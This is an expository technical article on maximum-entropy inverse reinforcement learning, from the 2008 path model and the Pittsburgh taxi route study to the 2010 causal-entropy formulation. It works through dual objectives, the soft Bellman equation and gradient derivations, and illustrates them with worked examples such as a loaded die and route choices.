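# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: its dual objective and how it is solved

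## Learning a reward from behaviour: the problem before 2008

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer what they are trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function that scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The maximum-entropy version of the inverse problem dates from 2008 and combines two older ideas: a way of imitating behaviour by matching averages, and a rule from statistical physics for choosing among probability distributions. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe its later form, maximum causal entropy, as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

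The practical reason to learn a reward from behaviour is that people can often do a task without being able to say how they trade off its competing goals. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the kerb, prefers some lanes and dislikes changing lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each of these goals should get. Copying a driver's exact movements would not work either, because the traffic is different the next day.

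### Routes as decision problems

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀ over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), and a reward function r(s,a). P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. In the inverse problem, the reward function is unknown. For a taxi driver, the states are road segments and the actions are the turns at the end of each segment. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions.

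A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, whose probability is p₀(s₀) times the policy and transition probabilities at each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ below 1, the total stays finite even if the trajectory never ends. An optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward.

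There is a second way to describe a policy, by where it goes. The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the driver is on segment s and takes turn a. The expected total reward is then Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), a plain weighted sum. As a function of the policy the same quantity is much more tangled, since an early turn changes every segment that comes after it. Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the traffic has to balance. For every segment s′,

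Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a),

where the last sum runs over all s and a. Visits to a segment equal the trips that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Conversely, any non-negative table that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, and dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for segment s gives that policy back.

### Too many rewards

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises all the rewards that would make it so. The problem is that many rewards do. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy collects nothing, so all policies are optimal, including the driver's. Expected reward is linear in r, so a policy that is optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for their sum and for any positive multiple of either. The solutions therefore form a cone with the zero reward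 at its tip.

Even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit to Stuart Russell in 1998. The choice among the remaining candidates matters because, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) stresses, they generalise differently. Ng and Russell suggested a heuristic for choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives, which a linear program can find. This preference is sensible, but it comes from the analyst, and nothing in the driver's behaviour supports it.

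### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng asked for less. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ might list the miles of motorway, the miles of local road and the number of left turns, and θ holds the unknown reward weights. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted sums of those quantities along a trajectory. Write μᴱ for the expert's. Then

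expected reward of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ·μ(π),

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μᴱ| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μᴱ‖.

If the two sets of feature expectations agree, the imitator gets the same expected reward as the expert whatever the true weights θ are, so nobody needs to know them. If the feature expectations differ by at most ε, the imitator's expected reward is at most ε lower than the expert's for any θ of length at most 1.

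Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round, it looks for the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it finds the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. They proved that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of features divided by (1−γ)²ε², up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the number of states. From the final list, a designer can pick a policy by eye, or mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory, so that the mixture's average feature expectations come within ε of μᴱ.

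Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. In the style that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned driver. The learned weight on collisions was positive for this style and negative for a courteous one. These results are encouraging evidence of imitation but weak evidence that the method recovers the demonstrator's reward, because there was no written-down reward to compare with. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their guarantee covers performance, not the recovery of θ.

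Feature matching does not distinguish between behaviours with the same feature averages, even when the behaviours are quite different. Suppose that three routes join two places and take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, that travel time is the only feature, and that a driver averages 16 minutes over many trips. The driver could be taking the 10-minute route 40% of the time and the 20-minute route otherwise, splitting trips 70–30 between the shortest and longest routes, or taking the 10-, 20- and 30-minute routes 50%, 40% and 10% of the time.

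Matching the average doesn't identify a useful reward either. Any negative weight on minutes makes the 10-minute route the only optimum, and any positive weight makes it the 30-minute route. An average of 16 minutes is optimal only if the weight is zero, which is the degenerate reward again. Ziebart and colleagues note more generally that when the demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal, matching it requires a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures match.

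In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) looked for the smallest weights under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative by a margin. They required a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration, measured for instance by counting the states that the teacher never visited. This rules out all-zero weights, which produce no margin. From one example path on a satellite image, the method learned to keep to the road, and from a different path it learned to stay hidden among the trees.

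The margin method works less well when the teacher is inconsistent. If a driver takes the 10-minute route on Monday and the 30-minute one on Tuesday, no weight on minutes makes both routes clearly the best. Slack variables permit violations with a penalty, but the method still produces one compromise weight and a planner that predicts a single best route. Ziebart and colleagues thought such inconsistency was common, because people are imperfect and a model's states rarely capture everything a person reacts to. Ratliff and colleagues had a fair defence, because they wanted to reproduce a teacher's paths without taking a position on whether a real reward lay behind them, and they considered feature matching a strong requirement in itself. Reproducing paths may be enough for steering a robot, but predicting how often a driver will take each route requires probabilities, which the margin method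 does not provide.

### Jaynes's principle and a loaded die

Many distributions fit the three-route example, so we need a rule for choosing one. In 1957, while recasting statistical mechanics as a form of inference, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with what is known. Claude Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. Entropy is strictly concave, so when the known facts are averages, at most one distribution satisfies Jaynes's rule.

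Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* takes an example from Jaynes's 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. A die has averaged 4.5 over many tosses, where a fair die would average 3.5, and the problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Giving four and five a probability of one half each would fit, but the average gives no reason to rule out sixes.

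Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, defended the maximum-entropy principle by counting. A given set of frequencies in M tosses can come about in many different orders, and for large M the logarithm of that number, divided by M, approaches the entropy of the frequencies. Rolling half fours and half fives gives an average of 4.5 and an entropy of 0.693, while the highest entropy possible with that average is 1.614. The higher-entropy frequencies can therefore arise in roughly exp(0.92M) times as many ways. Jaynes did not conclude that a real die must produce them, because the prediction holds only if the stated averages include every constraint at work. A lasting mismatch is evidence of a missing constraint. Similarly, if drivers avoid a bridge for a reason that no feature records, the maximum-entropy distribution will give too much probability to routes that cross it.

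Finding the distribution is a constrained maximisation, and the standard tool is Lagrangian duality. The first step is to replace the requirement on the average by an extra term in the score:

L(p,θ) = H(p) + θ(Σ k pₖ − 4.5).

This is the Lagrangian, and θ is a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a price on the average: a positive θ raises the score of distributions whose mean is above 4.5 and lowers the score of those below. Now hold θ fixed and maximise over p, keeping the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each face to zero gives −log pₖ − 1 + θk = constant, so that

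pₖ = exp(θk) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = exp(θ) + exp(2θ) + … + exp(6θ).

The answer is an exponential distribution in the measured quantity, with the multiplier as its parameter. Z, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, is the partition function. Putting this p back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of θ alone, the dual function:

g(θ) = log Z(θ) − 4.5θ.

The last step is to minimise g. If a distribution has a mean of exactly 4.5, the extra term is zero and its score is just its entropy. That entropy cannot exceed g(θ), which is the best score over all distributions. Each θ therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of distributions with that mean, and minimising g finds the lowest bound. The slope of g is the mean under the current p minus 4.5. Its second derivative is the variance of the toss, which is positive, so g is convex and has one minimum. At the minimum the slope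 is zero, so p has a mean of 4.5 and its entropy equals the bound, which makes it the highest entropy possible for that mean.

| θ | Mean of the toss | g(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 1.792 |
| 0.2 | 4.07 | 1.649 |
| 0.371 | 4.50 | 1.614 |
| 0.5 | 4.77 | 1.632 |

At θ = 0 the die is fair and its mean is too low. The slope of the dual function there is −1, so θ has to increase to reach the minimum. At the minimum, the probabilities run from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six. The dual function has an explicit formula, which includes the logarithm of a sum of six exponentials, but the θ that minimises it has to be found numerically. With several known averages, there is one multiplier for each, and at the minimum each average equals the derivative of log Z with respect to its multiplier. An average of 7 has no solution because no roll exceeds 6. For an average of exactly 6, θ goes to infinity.

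The same calculation works for the three routes, using minutes instead of spots and an average of 16 instead of 4.5. The multiplier is −0.064 per minute, and the routes get 55.4%, 29.2% and 15.4% of the trips. The multiplier can be read as a reward weight, which imperfect behaviour no longer forces to zero. This driver mildly dislikes travel time: ten extra minutes cut a route's probability by a little under half.

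The inferred weight depends on what counts as one outcome. Splitting the 20-minute route into two near-identical variants gives the pair 42% of the trips and moves the weight from −0.064 to −0.085, even though the driver's average has not changed. Jaynes acknowledged a related weakness for continuous quantities, where the answer varies with the choice of scale. Anyone applying the maximum-entropy principle to sequences of decisions must therefore define the outcomes, and in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues chose complete paths.

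## 2008: a maximum-entropy distribution over whole paths

The die calculation carries over almost unchanged when the outcomes are complete paths. Ziebart and colleagues started with deterministic dynamics, where every action has only one possible result, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. A path ζ is then a sequence of choices. Its feature counts f(ζ) are the sums of the features of its segments, such as its miles of interstate and its number of hard left turns. The average counts over the demonstrated trips, written f̃, are the expert's feature expectations without discounting.

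As with the three routes, many distributions match the averages, and some are silly. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, describes one that puts a month's 136 miles of interstate into a single trip by driving in circles. Maximising entropy spreads the miles over many trips instead.

The Lagrangian has the same form as for the die, with one multiplier per feature:

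L(P,θ) = H(P) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃),

where the sum runs over all paths. Maximising over P, by the same steps as before, gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)).

Since θ·f(ζ) is the path's total reward, the multipliers are reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. Putting P back into the Lagrangian gives the dual objective and its gradient:

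g(θ) = log Z(θ) − θ·f̃,

∇g(θ) = Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃.

The gradient is the expected feature counts under the model minus the drivers' feature counts, f̃. If the model's paths include too much interstate driving, a gradient descent step lowers the reward for interstates. At the minimum the two counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. Because the demonstrations are a sample, f̃ has some error, but the bound on that error grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and a penalty on the weights can account for the error.

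Minimising g is also maximum likelihood estimation. The log probability of a demonstrated path is θ·f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and its average over the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), which is −g(θ). Someone who doesn't accept Jaynes's principle can therefore still fit the exponential formula as an ordinary statistical model, but needs another reason for choosing that formula. Ziebart and colleagues call the log-likelihood convex, as do Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but it is concave because g is convex. The error is harmless, because a concave function has no local maxima below its global maximum where an uphill search could get stuck.

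Real trips have different destinations, so each has its own set of possible paths and its own Z. The drivers' weights are the same for every trip, and the dual objective averages log Z over the trips.

### Summing over paths without listing them

Each segment of Pittsburgh's road network has about three continuations, so a trip of 50 segments is one of roughly 3⁵⁰, or 7 × 10²³, sequences of turns, too many for any computer to add up one by one. Ziebart and colleagues' Algorithm 1 avoids adding them individually by using the endings that paths share.

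Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from segment s to the destination. Each of these paths begins with some action a, which earns r(s,a) and leads to a next segment s′. Grouping the paths by first action gives

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)) Z(s′), with Z = 1 at the destination.

The backward pass starts with Z = 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, then applies this equation to every segment, over and over. After n rounds, Z(s) covers every path of up to n segments. One round in Pittsburgh takes about 900,000 multiplications, one per action. The probability of an action is the share of Z(s) that comes from paths beginning with it:

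P(a|s) = exp(r(s,a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).

The forward pass then starts with probability 1 at the origin, divides it at each junction according to these probabilities, and adds up the expected visits to each segment. Multiplying each segment's visits by its features and summing over segments gives the expected feature counts in the gradient. This version of the algorithm appears in Ziebart and colleagues' companion paper. The listing in the original paper starts the backward pass with Z = 1 at every state, so it also counts paths that never reach the destination.

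A small network illustrates the backward and forward passes. A direct road from A to B takes 20 minutes. Another road takes 5 minutes from A to a junction C, where two roads of 15 minutes each lead to B. Each minute reduces the reward by 0.1. The backward pass gives Z(B) = 1 and Z(C) = 2 exp(−1.5) = 0.446. At A, the direct road contributes exp(−2) = 0.135 and the road to C contributes exp(−0.5) × 0.446 = 0.271, so Z(A) = 0.406. A driver at A takes the direct road with probability 1/3 and the road to C with probability 2/3. The forward pass splits the traffic at C evenly, so each of the three routes gets one third of the trips.

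### When the sum is infinite

A road network has infinitely many paths to a destination, because a path can circle the block any number of times before it arrives. Z is finite only if the weight of a path shrinks faster with length than the number of paths grows. Suppose every segment has three continuations and a reward of −c. The paths with n segments then contribute roughly (3e⁻ᶜ)ⁿ, and the sum converges only if c exceeds log 3, about 1.10. The penalty of 0.064 per minute that suited a choice among three routes is far too small here, because with one-minute segments 3 exp(−0.064) is 2.81, well above 1. Z can therefore diverge even when every reward is negative, as Ziebart and colleagues warn.

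*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) proves the general condition for Z to be finite. Z is finite when the matrix of exponentiated rewards between all segments other than the destination has a largest eigenvalue below 1, and infinite when that eigenvalue is above 1. A quick sufficient test for finiteness is whether the exponentiated rewards leaving each segment sum to less than 1. With linear rewards, the weights that satisfy the eigenvalue condition form a convex set.

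If the demonstrated trips end, the best weights always lie in the set where Z, the sum over all paths, is finite, because the dual objective is infinite outside it. An optimiser can still step outside that set before it reaches them. The Google Maps team saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled the spikes through the starting weights, the step sizes and the stopping rule. Stopping the backward pass after a fixed number of rounds keeps Z finite, but if the full sum diverges, most of the probability falls on the longest paths the cut-off allows.

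Ziebart and colleagues correctly state that Z converges for problems with a fixed finite horizon. Their claim that it also always converges in infinite-horizon problems with discounting cannot be right if taken literally. With bounded rewards, discounting keeps every path's total reward above some fixed number, so every path adds at least a fixed positive amount to Z. Since there are infinitely many paths, Z diverges.

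### Label bias

The main probabilistic alternative in 2008 was an action-based model, which assigns probabilities one junction at a time. It makes P(a|s) proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the reward of taking action a in state s and then following the best route. In the small network above, the best route along either road out of A takes 20 minutes, so each road gets 50% of the trips. The trips through C then split evenly again, so the direct road gets 50% and the other two routes get 25% each, although all three take equally long. Ziebart and colleagues use the same three-path layout and point out that the probabilities change on the return trip, because three roads lead out of B and each gets a third.

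This is label bias, a term from work on conditional random fields, which are models for labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, describes the path model for deterministic dynamics as a conditional random field over the whole chain of decisions. The action-based model compares a route only with the alternatives at each junction, so it gives less probability to routes through areas with many junctions. The best route may not be the most probable. If one of the two routes through C takes 19 minutes instead of 20, the action-based model gives it 28% of the trips and the slower direct road 47%, while the path model gives them 36% and 32%.

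However, the path model does not account for similarity between paths, as the split 20-minute route already showed. If the two roads from C merely pass on opposite sides of the same block, most people would say there are two routes, and 50–25–25 looks more sensible than three equal shares. Label bias is a good reason to prefer the path model, but a weaker one when the paths are not real alternatives.

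### The Pittsburgh taxi study

To test the model, Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. The drivers covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The researchers matched the traces to the road map with a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles and keeps those that agree with the readings. They then split the traces at long stops, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403.

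Each path had 22 feature counts: miles by road type, by speed category and by number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. Given a test trip's origin and destination, each model had to predict the route.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
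| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model did best on every measure, and the differences are small but statistically significant at the 1% level. It beat the best rival by 1.05 percentage points on distance matched and by 2.23 points on the stricter measure, or about 165 of 7,403 trips.

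The log probabilities differ more, by 1.06, which means that the path model gives a typical trip about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model does. This comparison matters most for a model whose main appeal is its probabilities, but some details are unclear. The table's caption refers to withheld trips, whereas the text says that this measure used the training set. The researchers also trained the path model on a fixed class of reasonably good paths, to save time and limit loops. If they used the same class to score the trips, part of the advantage comes from ruling out bad paths beforehand.

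Later evidence makes the path model's advantage look less secure. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares path and action-based models on 360,000 validation trips in nine metropolitan areas. With linear rewards, the path model reproduced 45.21% of driving routes exactly and the action-based model 45.24%. The action-based model also gave the real routes a higher likelihood. With the most flexible rewards, the path model was 0.19 percentage points ahead for cars and 0.56 behind for mopeds and scooters. A hybrid that sums over all paths for the first few steps and assumes the single best route after that did slightly better than either. The Google Maps team suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest.

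The Pittsburgh results are also weak evidence about Algorithm 1 as printed, because they used a restricted class of paths. Snoswell and colleagues ran the 2008 algorithm on taxi trips in Porto, a network of 292,604 road segments, and it matched roughly a tenth as much distance as taking the shortest route. Their exact version of the two passes beat the shortest route. Random transitions cannot explain the 2008 algorithm's poor result, because Porto's roads are deterministic, like Pittsburgh's. A likelier cause is how the printed algorithm handles where and when trips end, since it assumes that all demonstrations have the same length.

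Better features helped more than the change of model did. In their companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues gave each road segment its own feature and added the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips had at least 90% of their distance matched. They also trained on 80% of the trips this time, so the features may not explain the whole gain.

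The companion paper also put the probabilities to a use that a best-route planner cannot serve, which is guessing the destination of a trip in progress. If a driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination).

The model gives a destination a lower probability if the route so far was a poor way of getting there. With 20% of a trip observed, its guesses were off by 5.8 km on average, against 7.3 km for Predestination, an earlier system that measures progress across a grid. With 80% observed, both were off by about 4 km.

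### Actions with uncertain results

A robot's wheels can slip, and then the same action may lead to different states. To cover such cases, Ziebart and colleagues imagine drawing an outcome o in advance, which fixes where every action would lead. Given o, the dynamics are deterministic, so the path formula applies to the paths that are compatible with o. Averaging over the draws gives

P(ζ) = Σₒ P(o) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ,o), summing over the o compatible with ζ.

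Every possible o has its own partition function, which makes this sum intractable in general. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(θ,o) is the same for every o. The constant then comes out of the sum, and what remains is the chance of the transitions along the path:

P(ζ) ≈ [exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)] × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

The taxi study doesn't depend on this step, because a given turn in a road network always leads to the same road. Snoswell and colleagues call the derivation heuristic and supply a stricter one. Among all path distributions that match the demonstrated features, this formula gives the one closest to what the transition probabilities alone would produce, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

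Snoswell and colleagues also found that Algorithm 1 does not compute the expected features of this distribution. Suppose the starting state and the result of every action are uniformly random. The algorithm's forward pass then gives equal visits to all states whatever the reward is, while the formula gives more weight to paths through rewarding states. This is because reward changes the odds of chance events in the formula, which amounts to modelling a risk-seeking agent, but not in the forward pass. On FrozenLake, a 16-square grid where moves slip at random, they learned rewards from 50 demonstrations with each method. The demonstrations had an average log-likelihood of −133 under the rewards from their exact algorithm and −336 under those from the 2008 one.

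## 2010: causal entropy and the derivation of the dual objective

A small example shows how risk-seeking the 2008 approximation for random transitions can be. Gleave and Toyer simplified it from one in Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A traveller can take a safe route to a goal, for a reward of 1, or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in an accident with a reward of −100. There is no discounting.

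The approximation weights each trip by its exponentiated reward times the chance of its transitions. The safe trip gets e, the successful shortcut 0.5e, and the accident 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The shortcut as a whole is therefore worth

log(0.5e + 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.31,

and the traveller takes it with probability 0.5e / (e + 0.5e), or one time in three. Its expected reward is really 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. With that value in the same exponential rule, the traveller would take the shortcut about once in 10²² trips.

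Under the approximation, nearly every trip by the shortcut also succeeds, although the real chance of success is one half under any policy. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes such an agent as choosing the next state itself, with a penalty of log P. Here the penalty for making success certain is log 2, or 0.69, so a reward of 1 shrinks only to 0.31.

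The error also affects reward inference. If a demonstrator always avoids the shortcut and the accident's reward is unknown, no value of that reward can explain the behavior. However low it is, the shortcut's value under the approximation stays at or above 1 − log 2, so the model predicts that the shortcut is taken at least a third of the time. To account for the avoidance, the fitted weights would have to penalize something else, such as taking the shortcut itself, and the model would then wrongly predict avoidance on a day when the shortcut was safe.

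### Counting only the randomness of choices

Maximising the exact entropy of paths, without the approximation, would not help. By the chain rule, the entropy of a path is the entropy of the traveller's choices plus the entropy of their outcomes, so choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes can raise it. Suppose that there are no rewards and that the traveller has two actions, one with a certain result and one that leads to any of eight places with equal probability. If the traveller picks the uncertain action with probability p, the path entropy is h(p) + p log 8, where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of the choice. The maximum is at p = 8/9, so the method favours the uncertain action even though no observed behaviour supports that preference.

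In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced path entropy with causal entropy, which leaves out the world's contribution. For a policy π it is

H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

the expected discounted sum of the randomness of each action choice, given the state in which the traveller makes it. In the example with eight places, causal entropy is highest at p = 1/2. The discount factor treats entropy in the same way as reward. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the world adds no entropy and the causal and path versions coincide.

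Causal entropy is "causal" because it conditions each action only on the states and actions that precede it. Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A|S), measures the uncertainty about the actions given the whole sequence of states, including states that come after the action. In the shortcut example, the safe route passes through an intermediate stop, so the next state always reveals which route the traveller took. The conditional entropy is therefore zero for every policy, and there is nothing to maximise. The causal entropy ranges from zero for a traveller who always takes the same route to log 2 for one who chooses evenly.

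Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the 2008 treatment of chance in a simulated pursuit game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, where each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. After training on five 40-step sequences, the causal model predicted the agents' actions in a further sequence consistently better than the 2008 treatment across six versions of the game. The test is small, and it favours the causal model by design because the simulated agents planned with the true probabilities. Still, it confirms that the difference between the models is large enough to affect predictions outside a contrived example.

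### Deriving the dual

The primal problem is to

maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μᴱ,

over all policies whose probabilities sum to one in every state. As before, μ(π) and μᴱ are the discounted feature expectations of the policy and of the expert. The recipe is the one that worked for the die, with one multiplier per feature:

L(π,θ) = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μᴱ).

Both H(π) and μ(π) are expected discounted sums along a trajectory, so they combine. Writing r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a),

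L(π,θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))] − θ·μᴱ.

For fixed θ, the last term is constant, and the remaining terms define a planning problem in which the agent receives reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

To solve it, let V(s) be the expected reward plus entropy that a policy collects from state s onwards, and let

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

be the same quantity after taking action a first, where the sum runs over next states s′. Add a multiplier λ(s) for the requirement that the probabilities in state s sum to one, and differentiate with respect to π(a|s). Changing the policy in state s matters only when the agent is there, so the derivative contains the expected discounted number of visits, ρ(s). Setting it to zero gives

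ρ(s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1] − λ(s) = 0,

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − [1 + λ(s)/ρ(s)].

The last bracket is the same for every action in s. It is also equal to V(s), because V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, and this equation makes that difference equal to the bracket for each of them. Hence

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Since these probabilities must sum to one,

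V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)).

This is the soft Bellman equation, and its solution V is the soft value function. The equation replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which behaves like a smoothed maximum. For two actions with values 1 and −49.5, the result is 1 to many decimal places. For two actions with value 1 each, it is 1.69, and the extra 0.69 is the entropy of choosing between them with equal probability.

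The point where the derivative is zero is a maximum here. In any one state, with the Q values held fixed, the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is a concave function of the action probabilities, and its maximum is log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Repeating this argument at each step, from the last back to the first, shows that no policy can beat the solution of the soft Bellman equation. Gleave and Toyer note that over an infinite horizon with γ below 1, applying the equation repeatedly converges to a unique V. In general, V has no formula because it appears on both sides of the equation, inside an exponential on the right.

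With deterministic transitions and no discounting, exponentiating both sides gives exp V(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)) exp V(s′). This is the 2008 backward pass with Z(s) = exp V(s), so the soft value of the starting state is the logarithm of the partition function. With random transitions, the causal version averages V over the possible next states. The 2008 approximation averages exp V and then takes the logarithm, so a single good outcome can dominate. Switching to the causal average changes the shortcut's value from 0.31 to −49.5.

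The last step is to put the policy back into the Lagrangian. Since −log π(a|s) = V(s) − Q(s,a), the reward plus entropy bonus at step t equals V(sₜ) minus γ times the expected V(sₜ₊₁). In the discounted sum, each step's second term cancels the next step's first term, and only the value of the starting state survives:

g(θ) = E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ,

where the expectation is over starting states. This is the dual objective. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, carry out the derivation for an infinite horizon, while Gleave and Toyer do it for a finite one, with a policy that may change over time. In both cases g is convex, because it is the maximum over policies of functions that are linear in θ.

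Subtracting the expert's causal entropy, which does not depend on θ, from the dual objective g gives the gap between the highest attainable reward plus entropy and the expert's reward plus entropy. Minimising g therefore means choosing the reward that makes this gap smallest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if some reward in the permitted class makes the expert optimal for reward plus entropy, the minimisers are exactly the rewards that do so.

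### The gradient

Minimising g requires its slope, and the only difficult part is the slope of V. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation turns the logarithm of a sum of exponentials into a weighted average, whose weights are exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which is the policy itself:

∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ∇V(s′)].

The slope of V in one state is the average feature vector there plus the discounted slope of V in the next state. Substituting the equation into itself again and again adds up the features along the whole trajectory, so ∇V(s) is the expected discounted feature sum of the soft-optimal policy starting from s. Averaging over starting states gives

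∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μᴱ,

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the weights θ. The gradient has the same form as in 2008, with a policy that treats chance correctly. Ziebart and colleagues print it with the opposite sign, as the gradient of the log-likelihood, which an algorithm follows uphill. Either way, evaluating it at a new θ means solving the planning problem again.

The shortcut shows the dual at work. Let the only feature be the number of accidents, so that reaching the goal is worth 0 and an accident is worth θ. A driver takes the shortcut on 10% of trips and so has 0.05 accidents per trip on average. The safe route has Q = 0 and the shortcut has Q = θ/2, which gives

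g(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ/2)) − 0.05θ.

At θ = 0, the model takes the shortcut half the time and has 0.25 accidents per trip. The slope of the dual objective is therefore 0.20, so θ must decrease to reach the minimum. The minimum is at θ = −2 log 9, or about −4.39, where the model takes the shortcut on 10% of trips. The dual objective at this minimum is 0.325, which is also the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

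### Why the dual solves the original problem

For any θ, g(θ) is at least as large as the causal entropy of every policy that matches the features, for the same reason as with the die. Strong duality holds when the lowest of these upper bounds equals the highest causal entropy among those policies, as it does in the example. Convex problems usually satisfy strong duality. The proof sketch by Ziebart and colleagues relies on convexity, but Gleave and Toyer say that the primal problem is not convex in general.

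The two claims don't conflict, because they refer to different variables. For example, suppose a delivery succeeds only if the driver makes two left turns in a row, and a wrong turn ends the trip. The driver turns left with probability p at the first junction and q at the second, and the demonstrations show a success rate of 0.25, so a matching policy must satisfy pq = 0.25. The policies (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) both match, but their average, (0.625, 0.625), has a success rate of 0.39 and does not. The set of matching policies is not convex because feature expectations depend on products of the probabilities of successive choices. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024) also attributes the non-convexity to the feature-matching constraint.

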